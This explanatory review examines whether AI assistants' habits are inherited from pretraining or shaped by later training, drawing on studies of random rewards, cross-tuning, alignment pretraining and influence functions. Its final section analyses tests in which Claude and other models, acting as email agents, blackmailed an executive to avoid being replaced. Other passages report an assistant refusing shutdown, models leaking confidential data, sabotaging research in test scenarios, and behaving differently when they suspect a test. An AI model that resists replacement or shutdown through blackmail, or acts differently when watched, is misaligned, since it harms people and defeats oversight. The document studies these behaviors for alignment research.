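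In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues use *clipping* to explain how random rewards could strengthen a habit. Without clipping, random rewards should have no net effect over time, because GRPO judges each response against the average of its group and the random pushes up and down cancel out. Clipping limits how much an update can raise a token's probability in proportion to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, while a token at 1% can only rise to 1.2%. Shao and colleagues proposed that this favors whatever the model already does often. When they removed clipping, the improvement from random rewards didn't appear in 650 steps, although performance in repeated runs went up or down by chance.

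Other researchers think the model had memorized the test. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the improvement to memorized answers. If this is right, the improvement still came from pretraining, but the model inherited answers rather than a way of reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that a model can be good at a task without having seen the test, and that this prior skill matters too.

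Chen and colleagues argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a useful learning signal, and they report similar gains in Llama and QwQ models. They also mention Oertell and colleagues, who attribute the gains to quirks of the algorithms and the evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu dispute the starting scores used in several results, including the random-reward result, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. This complaint is reasonable, because Shao and colleagues found that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt could raise the starting score considerably.

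The training prompts also matter. Clay and colleagues reproduced the gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations, the model barely improved on one mathematics test and got worse on another. They think random rewards help only when the prompts are narrow and the model already leans strongly toward the right answers.

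The best evidence that the starting model matters comes from Mao and colleagues. They took one OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and another from just after the start of *mid-training*, a later stage that uses more carefully chosen and task-focused text. They trained each checkpoint 16 times on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. When trained on responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When trained on responses from the later checkpoint, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. Because both models received the same responses and rewards, the difference must come from the models. The problems were newly generated, so memorization is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

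However, when twelve mid-training checkpoints were trained on their own responses, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Researchers still don't agree on how random rewards produce gains. But the rewards were designed not to favor code, correct answers or anything else, so Qwen's increased use of code can't be evidence that they favored code.

### Unrewarded behavior that rises with rewarded behavior

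The same mistake is possible when the reward is sensible. Suppose that developers reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for correct answers, with 1 point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one, and $\beta = 0.5$. Treat MATH-500 as if it were a single problem. The formula then multiplies the probability of each right answer by $e^{2} \approx 7.4$ before scaling, and leaves each wrong one alone. Answers with code are right more often, so their average multiplier is higher:

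$$\frac{0.609 \times 7.4 + 0.391}{0.280 \times 7.4 + 0.720} \approx 1.75$$

The odds of using code rise by this factor, from about 1.86 to 3.26, and the share of answers with code rises from 65% to about 77%. Yet correct answers receive the same reward with or without code. The habit spreads because it tends to accompany correct answers, much as selection on one trait can change another when the two share genes.

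The label *reinforced* is therefore ambiguous. Reward training made the code more common, but the reward gave no credit for code itself. Developers could see this by scoring equally correct answers with and without code. Similarly, training with a judge who likes accurate answers might make an assistant give more compliments, if the model's more accurate answers happened to begin with them.

Reward training can make a habit that isn't itself rewarded more or less common, depending on how often the habit accompanies correct answers in a particular model. Shao and colleagues found that OLMo2-7B-SFT, a version of OLMo 2 trained on demonstrations, wrote code in 98% of its answers but was right only 21% of the time with code, compared with 40% without. Rewarding correct answers made it use code less. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same kind of reward made code much more common at first, but its use gradually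 declined as the model's answers in ordinary language became more accurate.

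## Experiments that separate inheritance from later training

The simplest way to find out where an assistant's habit came from is to look for it in the base model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, already used code frequently before reward training, but anyone who tested it only afterward would attribute the habit to that training. Researchers have also swapped the fine-tuning data of two base models, changed the pretraining text, traced outputs to particular documents, and replaced the reward with a random one. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same behavior.

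### Comparing an assistant with its base model

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, one of the tasks the model most prefers, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. The message stopped just before the user announced the result. When the model continued the message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

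They repeated this with every pairing of five preferred and five dispreferred tasks, and swapped which task went with heads, for 50 versions in all. Sonnet 4.5 consistently gave the preferred outcome a higher probability, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. The swap rules out a bias toward the word "heads" as the explanation. Since the base model doesn't favor either task, Sonnet 4.5 must have acquired this behavior after pretraining.

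The comparison doesn't show whether demonstrations or rewards were responsible. It also leaves unclear what the model acquired, because the model was continuing the user's text, and post-training mostly concerns the assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The network as a whole may have taken on the assistant's preferences, it may have learned to predict situations that go the way the assistant would like, or the assistant's traits may have carried over to the other characters the network writes. In the last case, the aversion to poisoning people could itself come from decent characters in the pretraining text, and post-training would only have spread it to a context where it didn't occur before.

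A base model can also do badly on a test because it continues the text of a question instead of answering it. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) measured how often three versions of OLMo 2 7B gave advice that lost sight of the user's goal. The rate was 35.2% for the base model, 24.8% after training on demonstrations and 9.6% after preference training. In one group of questions, the rate fell from 91.4% to 31.4% after the demonstrations. This drop is weak evidence about where bad advice comes from, because the base model had probably been continuing the text. In another group, where the user had a practical constraint and was also distressed, the rate was 52.3% both before and after the demonstrations, then fell to 13.8% after preference training. This second drop is easier to interpret because the model could already answer questions before preference training.

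The same problem affects mathematics scores. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that Qwen base models scored much lower with the official chat template, the markers that normally surround a user's message. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reward training only restored the score it had without the template. A fair comparison should therefore use a format that each model can handle. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also recommends examining more of a base model's responses, since a behavior missing from the first may appear in later ones.

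Testing the model after every stage narrows down the source of a behavior, but each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced. Preference training might have its effect only because the model was trained on demonstrations first. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by comparing five training routes that all begin with demonstrations. One stops there, one adds preference training, one adds reinforcement learning, and two add both in opposite orders.

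Testing models after each stage of training can also identify behavior they learned from demonstrations. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models' positions on value-laden topics changed very early in training on demonstrations, and that preference training then changed them little. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral than models trained on another dataset, probably because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers. Preference training might have had a larger effect if the preferred and rejected answers had differed more in the positions they expressed.

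### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Biologists sometimes swap eggs between nests to see whether the chicks grow up to resemble their parents or the birds that raised them. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did something similar with language models, which they called cross-tuning. They studied cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to an equivalent one with a 10% mortality rate.

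Each of their tests compares answers to two versions of a question. In the test for anchoring, or relying too much on a number mentioned earlier, one version asks what share of some equipment to allocate to a new purpose. The other asks the same question, but first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If the model picks a larger share in the second version, it gets a positive score. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means no systematic bias. The researchers measured 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each.

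Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the datasets that developers had originally used to turn them into assistants. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. The researchers trained both models on both datasets, using LoRA and a reduced version of Flan. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples.

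Changing only the random seed changed the bias scores considerably. On negativity bias, the three runs of OLMo finetuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. Scores averaged over the seeds partly matched the original assistants' pattern of biases, with correlations of 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

To find out whether the base model or the dataset mattered more, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and asked which models lay close together. One of their measures was the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its own group, and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group, its silhouette score is

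$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An average near 1 means the groups are compact and well separated, while an average near 0 means the grouping explains little. Grouping by base model gave 0.104. Grouping by dataset gave 0.028, not far above the 0.014 for random groups. Only the grouping by base model was statistically significant. Given scores for individual scenarios, an algorithm with no information about the models' origins also sorted the models almost perfectly by base model.

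Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining. Their results suggest that the base model matters more than the dataset, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and most of the variation followed neither grouping. On average, models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases, and models with the same dataset were about 4% closer together than models with different datasets. Grouping by dataset became significant with the scenario scores, so the demonstrations had some effect too.

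They then checked six assistants that other teams had made by fully fine-tuning Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B. Grouping by base model again gave the higher silhouette score, 0.096 against 0.014. The main result is therefore less likely to be an artifact of LoRA. But there are only ten ways to split six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect split by base model would happen by chance one time in ten.

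OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment shows that biases tend to follow the base model but can't show whether the pretraining text is the cause. Both datasets consist of demonstrations, so it also can't show how training with a reward would affect inherited biases. In *Value Drifts*, by contrast, the choice of demonstrations clearly changed the models' responses. The two studies measured different traits, and there is no reason to expect later training to affect all traits in the same way.

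### Dispositions that a base model does not show

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is instead of by its logic. On valid arguments, base OLMo scored 0.04 and base T5 scored −0.03, neither significantly different from zero. The original OLMo assistant scored −0.32, and the original T5 assistant scored 0.50. Someone who compared each assistant with its base model would conclude that both acquired their biases in post-training.

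Cross-tuning suggests otherwise, because the direction of the bias depended on the base model, not the dataset. OLMo's average score was −0.20 with Tulu-2 and −0.23 with Flan, while T5's was 0.08 with Tulu-2 and 0.10 with Flan. On invalid arguments, the original OLMo assistant differed even more from its base model, scoring 0.53 when the base model scored 0.00, but the cross-tuning experiment didn't include that measure.

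Itzhak and colleagues explain this as a latent bias, which a model acquires in pretraining but shows only after fine-tuning. This is more plausible given that the base models scored 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, where guessing among the four answers gives about 25%. A model that can barely answer multiple-choice questions will show no consistent bias in its answers, whatever it learned in pretraining. A behavior's absence from the base model is therefore weak evidence that it was acquired later, unless the base model can do the task.

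However, a latent disposition could explain any behavior that training produces, because a base model is in a loose sense disposed to everything it can learn. The claim becomes testable if we take it to mean that two base models will respond differently to the same training. OLMo and T5 ended 0.33 apart on belief bias after both were trained on Flan. Fine-tuning was probably necessary for the bias to appear, but the base model determined its direction.

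An inherited disposition may also consist only of the parts of a later behavior. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) varied how often certain simple problem-solving steps followed one another in the pretraining data. Models that had seen more of these chains learned to combine the steps into shortcuts sooner and more reliably during reinforcement learning. A control model that saw the steps about as often, but without the extra chaining, did not learn the shortcuts as well. Reinforcement learning built the shortcuts from the inherited steps and some practice at chaining them, rather than amplifying finished shortcuts that the base models already had.

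### Changing the pretraining data

The most direct test is to pretrain several models on data that differ only in the text of interest, then give them identical post-training. This is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at about $35,000 for each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models, which are far smaller than leading assistants.

One experiment tested whether text about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI. The researchers pretrained four models, the first on ordinary, unfiltered data. For the second, they removed documents about AI, using a list of terms that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two had unfiltered data plus machine-written documents, making up about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

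Each test question gave the model a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The machine-written documents covered scenarios like those in the 2,671 main questions. The researchers held out another 1,503 questions, taken from textbook material, and wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. The last column shows results on the main questions after post-training, with an instruction to be a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

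| Pretraining data | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect. The effect also appeared on the held-out questions, so the model hadn't just memorized answers. However, all the questions came from writing about AI safety. The misaligned examples made no difference on the held-out questions.

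Post-training used about 2.15 million demonstrations, followed by 270,000 preference comparisons. It reduced the gap between the unfiltered model and the one with aligned examples from about 36 percentage points to 24. Under Orzack and Sober's controlled comparison for inertia, the remaining gap, about two thirds of the original, counts as inherited. This persistence doesn't extend to every trait, since post-training removed most of the differences that the same documents had produced on personality tests.

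The model with misaligned examples is harder to explain, because it had the highest rate before post-training but ended up well below the unfiltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behavior early in training may make that behavior easier for post-training to target. They cite similar findings that toxic text can help a model learn what to avoid. But they say their post-training safety data mostly concerned misuse by people, not deception or power-seeking by AIs. They use this mismatch to explain why the model with aligned examples got slightly worse, from 9% to 13%, when it had no special instruction. It isn't obvious why post-training aimed at something else should have worked so well on the model with misaligned examples.

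Part of the improvement also came before post-training. The model's misalignment rate dropped early in mid-training, even though the share of misaligned documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues found no clear explanation for the drop. They trained each model only once, so chance may have contributed.

Timing also seems to matter. Adding documents late had a bigger effect on the base model, but less of that effect lasted through post-training. When the researchers added misaligned documents only during mid-training, the base model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time, compared with 74% when they added them in a final stage of one billion tokens. After post-training, the rates were 42% and 43%, still above the unfiltered model's 34%, as one would expect if the models had inherited the behavior. Aligned documents in the final stage reduced the base model's rate to 1%, but without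 the special instruction it rose to 15% after post-training.

The experiment shows that pretraining text can cause a difference that survives some post-training, but not that a well-behaved assistant must have inherited its good behavior. The OLMo 2 7B assistant, without any of the added documents, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time under the same instruction. Two models can reach the same low rate in different ways, much as sharks and dolphins separately evolved streamlined bodies.

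Choosing between two written options may also differ from acting. Tice and colleagues didn't test the models on long tasks with tools or train them with reinforcement learning. Stories about well-behaved AIs had much less effect than documents about specific dilemmas, though Anthropic has also trained models on such stories.

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) combined controlled pretraining with reinforcement learning, using even smaller models and only mathematics. The pretraining data included up to three collections of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain code, each in a recognizable style, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language, so the researchers could tell which collection an answer resembled. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct answers in any style.

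During reward training, a model with 150 million parameters that had seen all three collections soon wrote almost entirely in the TinyGSM style. The researchers then pretrained two models on TinyGSM, one with four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight. Before reward training, both models wrote in a similar mixture of styles. The four-copy model used the OpenMathInstruct1 style 62% of the time and the TinyGSM style 28%, but it switched to TinyGSM during the training. The eight-copy model switched to OpenMathInstruct1, although its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate at first, and its final accuracy was lower.

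Comparing each model with its own base would not have revealed why they diverged, because the two base models behaved so similarly. The difference in pretraining data had little visible effect on behavior until reward training. The result also shows that reward doesn't always amplify the most common or most successful inherited behavior. Model size also affected the outcome. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on all three collections, ended up using ordinary language most often, although that had been its rarest style.

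### Tracing an output to training documents

Pretraining a new model for every document one suspects would be impossible. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead estimate how adding a document to the training data would change a particular output:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L(z,\theta)$ is its prediction error on document $z$, and $f(\theta)$ is the log-probability of the output. Training on $z$ moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla L(z,\theta)$, which reduces that error, while $\nabla f(\theta)$ is the direction that makes the output more likely. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the error on all the training data. Its inverse shrinks the step in directions where changing the parameters would sharply raise the error on the rest of the data. A positive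 score means that more text like $z$ should make the output more likely.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used an approximation that worked for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked an assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refused and said that it enjoyed living and learning.

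For the largest model, the most influential passage Grosse and colleagues found came from a science fiction story in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. They concluded that models play such roles mainly by imitating similar behavior in their training text, not by sophisticated planning.

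The example fits inheritance well, but it doesn't test inheritance against later training. The assistant that refused was a fine-tuned model, while Grosse and colleagues calculated influences on pretrained models and searched only pretraining text. Their search could not have found fine-tuning examples, even if the refusal had come mostly from them. They also searched just a fraction of the pretraining data, and influence was usually spread over many passages.

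The method itself is also open to doubt because its formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which is rarely true of a large network. Grosse and colleagues accept that their scores approximate the effect of a small local adjustment better than that of a full retraining. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing training examples or changing their weight.

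In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions by retraining small models. They collected every sentence they could find that had some property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact, and trained one model with those sentences and one without. If only the first model learned the property, those sentences were probably responsible, and influence functions should have ranked them highly. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they didn't always have the property.

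Sindlinger and colleagues also review a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential only 30–55% of the time. In another study they review, a standard search by matching words was better than influence scores at finding documents that stated a fact. But when Dai and colleagues removed the sentences with the highest influence scores, accuracy on grammar fell more than when they removed random ones. The scores can therefore help decide which documents to test by retraining, but they can't replace the retraining.

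*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) extends data attribution to reward training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. TracIn, an established attribution method, uses checkpoints saved during training to measure whether learning from an example would have helped produce a behavior. To measure how much each stage of training contributed to an assistant's habit, researchers would need comparable scores for pretraining documents, demonstrations and rewarded responses. Grosse and colleagues called the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning an important problem for future work.

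### Changing the reward and following the behavior over time

If a reward maintains a habit, removing the reward should weaken the habit. To test this, developers would have to continue training with the reward set to zero and the KL penalty kept. The best possible distribution is then the starting model's own, according to the formula that Korbak and colleagues explain.

Suppose a habit appears in 20% of the starting model's replies and reward training raises it to 60%. If training then continues without the reward, the habit should fall back toward 20%, and the 40 points it loses are the contribution of the reward training. The remaining 20% came from earlier stages. If the starting model had already been trained on demonstrations, a comparison with the base model would be needed to find out how much of that 20% was inherited. The habit would also fall if it had only accompanied something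 else that the reward favored, as code accompanied correct answers in Qwen.

Developers could instead reverse the reward and measure how quickly the habit declines. An inherited habit might decline more slowly, but the speed also depends on the size of the penalty and how often the model shows the habit. A slow decline is therefore good evidence of inheritance only if the habit declines faster in a similar model that learned it in post-training and showed it equally often at the start.

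Among the experiments described here, those with random rewards come closest to removing the reward. Besides comparing two OLMo 2 checkpoints, Mao and colleagues trained one checkpoint on prompts made of random tokens and found little improvement when the prompts contained no cues about the task. The behaviors that random rewards bring out therefore depend on the prompts as well as on what the model already has.

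*Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that random rewards had only a marginal effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a post-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some of the base model's larger gain may have come from practice with the chat format, which the Instruct version no longer needed.

Measurements during training can help separate such effects. Zhao and colleagues tracked the style and accuracy of answers throughout training and found that the switch to a single style coincided with the largest rise in accuracy. With a stronger KL penalty, some answers were still in ordinary language at the end, although the TinyGSM style dominated. The penalty preserved part of one inherited habit while the reward training favored another.

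The five kinds of experiment have different weaknesses, so they are most convincing in combination:

| Experiment | What it varies | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Compare an assistant with its base model | Whether the model has had post-training | The base model may have a disposition it can't show, or may fail because of the test's format |
| Swap fine-tuning data between base models | The base model and the demonstrations, independently | Base models differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text |
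| Change the pretraining data | The text of interest, with the same post-training afterward | Results from small models and simple tests may not carry over, and single runs leave room for chance |
| Trace an output to documents | The weight of each document, by estimate only | High scores may reflect something other than the behavior in question, and the search may leave out post-training data |
| Remove, randomize or reverse the reward | What the reward favors, while training continues | The behavior may change along with something else, or may be too rare for the reward to affect |

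## A worked case: why Claude models blackmailed in tests

Anthropic has used several of these methods on a harmful behavior of its own models. In 2025 it reported that Claude models, working as email agents at a simulated company, often blackmailed the person who was about to replace them. Anthropic never meant to train this behavior, and a year later it concluded that the behavior came largely from pretraining. That is plausible, but the experiments are better evidence that Anthropic's fixes work than that pretraining was the cause.

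### The blackmail test

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the main version of the test. The model plays Alex, an AI that reads and sends email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. Its instructions make serving American interests its main goal. From the emails it learns that the company now prefers a more global strategy, that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will replace Alex with another system that afternoon, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers tried to rule out gentler options, so the emails imply that colleagues have already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive can't be reached. In an earlier version, the man having the affair is an engineer. Willison's blog post, also titled *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes that version from the Claude 4 system card.

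Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in 96% of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%. Rates for other companies' models ranged from 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero for Llama 4 Maverick, with GPT-4.1 at 80% and GPT-4o at 15%. In a version where the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities, Opus 4 still blackmailed him 86% of the time, but Sonnet 4 did so 25% of the time and GPT-4.1 never did. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

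These rates don't estimate how often the models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Anthropic had repeatedly revised the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave. A member of Anthropic's alignment team said the aim was to get results "visceral enough to land with people", particularly policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026). The models may also have behaved differently because the situation looked artificial. When Opus 4 was instructed to consider first whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test.

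As with flattery, the fact that many companies' models behave alike doesn't show whether the behavior came from pretraining or from similar post-training.

### Three explanations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considered three explanations. The first is that the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded this kind of behavior. The second is that the behavior had spread from other training, such as capabilities training. For example, a model rewarded for finishing difficult coding tasks might learn to get past whatever stands in its way. The third is that safety training had left a gap, where the model reverted to its pretraining prior, the distribution of behaviors the base model would produce.

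They think the gap in training was largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its training for good behavior was ordinary chats without tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly chatted with, but it didn't cover an agent in charge of a mailbox. On this account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what pretraining led it to expect of an AI in such a story.

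A test with different names gives this some support. Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in another honeypot, a scenario that tempts the model to misbehave, in this case by sabotaging cancer research. Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when its name was Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. The effect of safety training seems to depend partly on the name, and the AI in the blackmail test is called Alex. But the comparison doesn't show where the behavior under other names came from. Either pretraining or capability training could have shaped it.

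### Stories, refusals and advice

To change the prior directly, Kutasov and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a base model further on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text. They first trained the model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that behave in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act, and then on a general set of chat transcripts. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less often in the honeypots than one that had only the chat training.

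They also tried training the finished Claude Sonnet 4 further on demonstrations. They averaged its results over three honeypots, which tested blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time before this training. Training on about 10,000 transcripts (some 30 million tokens) of an assistant resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. Sonnet 4 already resisted most of the time, so it may have had little to learn from more examples of the same behavior.

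Training worked much better when the answers included ethical reasoning. The researchers got such answers by giving the model extra instructions as it wrote, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training on the answers. The training lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

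Just 3 million tokens of quite different data did as well as the larger set. In these conversations, the user has the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. One user, who runs cybersecurity for a power grid, asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. The assistant discusses the tradeoffs but leaves the threshold to the people responsible for the grid. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers skipped this step, the misalignment rate was 19%.

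Kutasov and colleagues infer that a model learns more from the reasons for good behavior than from examples alone. Other experiments suggest that this depends on the setting. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer began with a sentence stating the rule, the figure rose to 94.5%. But a sentence unrelated to boxes also raised it, to 62.5%, and De la Fuente and Conmy could not explain why.

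In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b three constitutions with the same rules. One justified the rules by a value, one said only that the constitution assigned them, and one gave no reason. Which constitution a model learned made little difference to how it behaved, so Anthropic's rewriting step may have improved the answers in ways other than adding reasons.

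The largest experiments with documents combined fiction with text about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Training on these documents reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in models that had only light chat training afterward. The 65% is for blackmail alone, so it isn't comparable with the 22% average for Sonnet 4. In related experiments, Anthropic found that training on documents about a model's specification before fine-tuning worked better than fine-tuning alone, with either 1,250 or 80,000 fine-tuning examples.

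Kutasov and colleagues then checked whether the improvement would last through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class, three of them with constitutional documents, and rewarded all four for harmless behavior. The versions with documents kept their advantage, and the baseline improved as well. In a separate experiment, they made the instructions in harmlessness chat tasks more varied and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Training on these tasks improved the model's honeypot results somewhat faster than training on the plain versions. This is fairly direct evidence of a gap in coverage, because the users' requests stayed the same.

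### Whether the cure identifies the cause

Kutasov and colleagues argue that the first two explanations are probably wrong because a better prior reduced misalignment without any change to later training, and because reinforcement learning reduced it further. But a better prior could also offset a bad reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model would blackmail Kyle 10% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9. A badly designed reward then multiplies the odds by ten, raising the rate to about 53%. If the developers keep that reward but add documents that cut the starting odds to a tenth, the rate returns to 10%. Removing the bad reward would have had the same effect. The documents' success therefore shows that the prior matters, but not that the prior was the original problem.

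The reinforcement learning runs used only environments that target harmlessness, which Kutasov and colleagues chose as the most likely to reduce misalignment. The results are reasonable evidence that rewards of this kind don't encourage blackmail. They provide very little evidence about rewards for coding or other capabilities, which are the main suspected causes in the second explanation. The models were trained on demonstrations of mathematics and coding before these runs, but the runs didn't reward either.

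OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, comes closer to testing the effect of capability training. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini with demonstrations and rewards for mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, and tested it on a slightly adapted version of the blackmail scenario. As reinforcement learning went on, the model improved on every other chat test of alignment, but not on blackmail. This fits an inherited behavior that capability training doesn't change, but it doesn't rule out that some of the rewards also encouraged blackmail.

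Training a model to use tools can make related behavior worse even when the examples look harmless. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 harmless tool-use transcripts written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Afterward, the model leaked confidential information in 15.5% of runs of another of Anthropic's 2025 scenarios, up from 4.6%. Blackmail remained below 3% in all of Dixit's models, too rare to support a conclusion.

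This looks like bad generalization from other training, but fine-tuning could also have weakened Llama's safety training and let an older tendency return, as in Ji and colleagues' work on rebound. Weakened safety training probably isn't the whole explanation, because training on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's transcripts of the same tasks led to less leaking (11.0%), even though general safety test results worsened by similar amounts across Dixit's models. All of this training used demonstrations, so it doesn't show what rewards for agentic tasks would do.

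A small amount of bad training data can also outweigh a much larger amount of good data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter for dispatching trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on examples where following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the fine-tuning examples with ones that favored profit reduced this to 13%. If a small share of bad rewards can have the same effect, the fault in Claude 4's training could have been small and easy to miss.

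The lasting gains that Kutasov and colleagues report may also depend on the training that followed. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests, compared with 60% for versions that had first learned a constitution. By 120 steps the difference had almost disappeared. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier gains may have survived reinforcement learning because the rewards didn't favor the opposite behavior. De la Fuente and Conmy found that even harmless fine-tuning could erase the effects of a model's alignment training, though it erased less when the model had also trained on documents.

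### The role of science fiction

Even if the blackmail came from pretraining, it needn't have come from stories about evil AI. Kutasov and colleagues infer, but did not test, that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. Anthropic was more definite on social media, writing that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* (2026) objects that the research doesn't establish this, and reports that many widely followed accounts repeated the claim as though it were established. *Hyperstition* here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about.

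In the discussion of the essay, its author suggests that the model may have imitated people instead. Many stories involve one person blackmailing another, and an employee about to lose a job is an obvious role for Alex. The scenario also resembles a plot, since the secret affair and the deadline have little purpose unless somebody uses them. Training on stories about admirable AIs could reduce blackmail whether the model had been imitating a fictional AI or a desperate employee. Another commenter defends Anthropic, arguing that the experiments do show that the prior matters, which makes Anthropic's explanation at least plausible.

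Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI from pretraining made a small model choose misaligned actions less often on written questions, which gives Anthropic's view some independent support. OpenAI's results on blackmail are harder to reconcile with it. Documents about AIs that behaved well reduced blackmail, as Anthropic would expect, but documents about AIs that behaved badly also reduced it, though by less. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made alignment more prominent to the model. Many of these documents discussed AI safety explicitly, so a novel about a murderous computer could have a different effect. Still, the result counts against the view that a model does whatever the AIs in its training text do.

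### Evidence that would settle it

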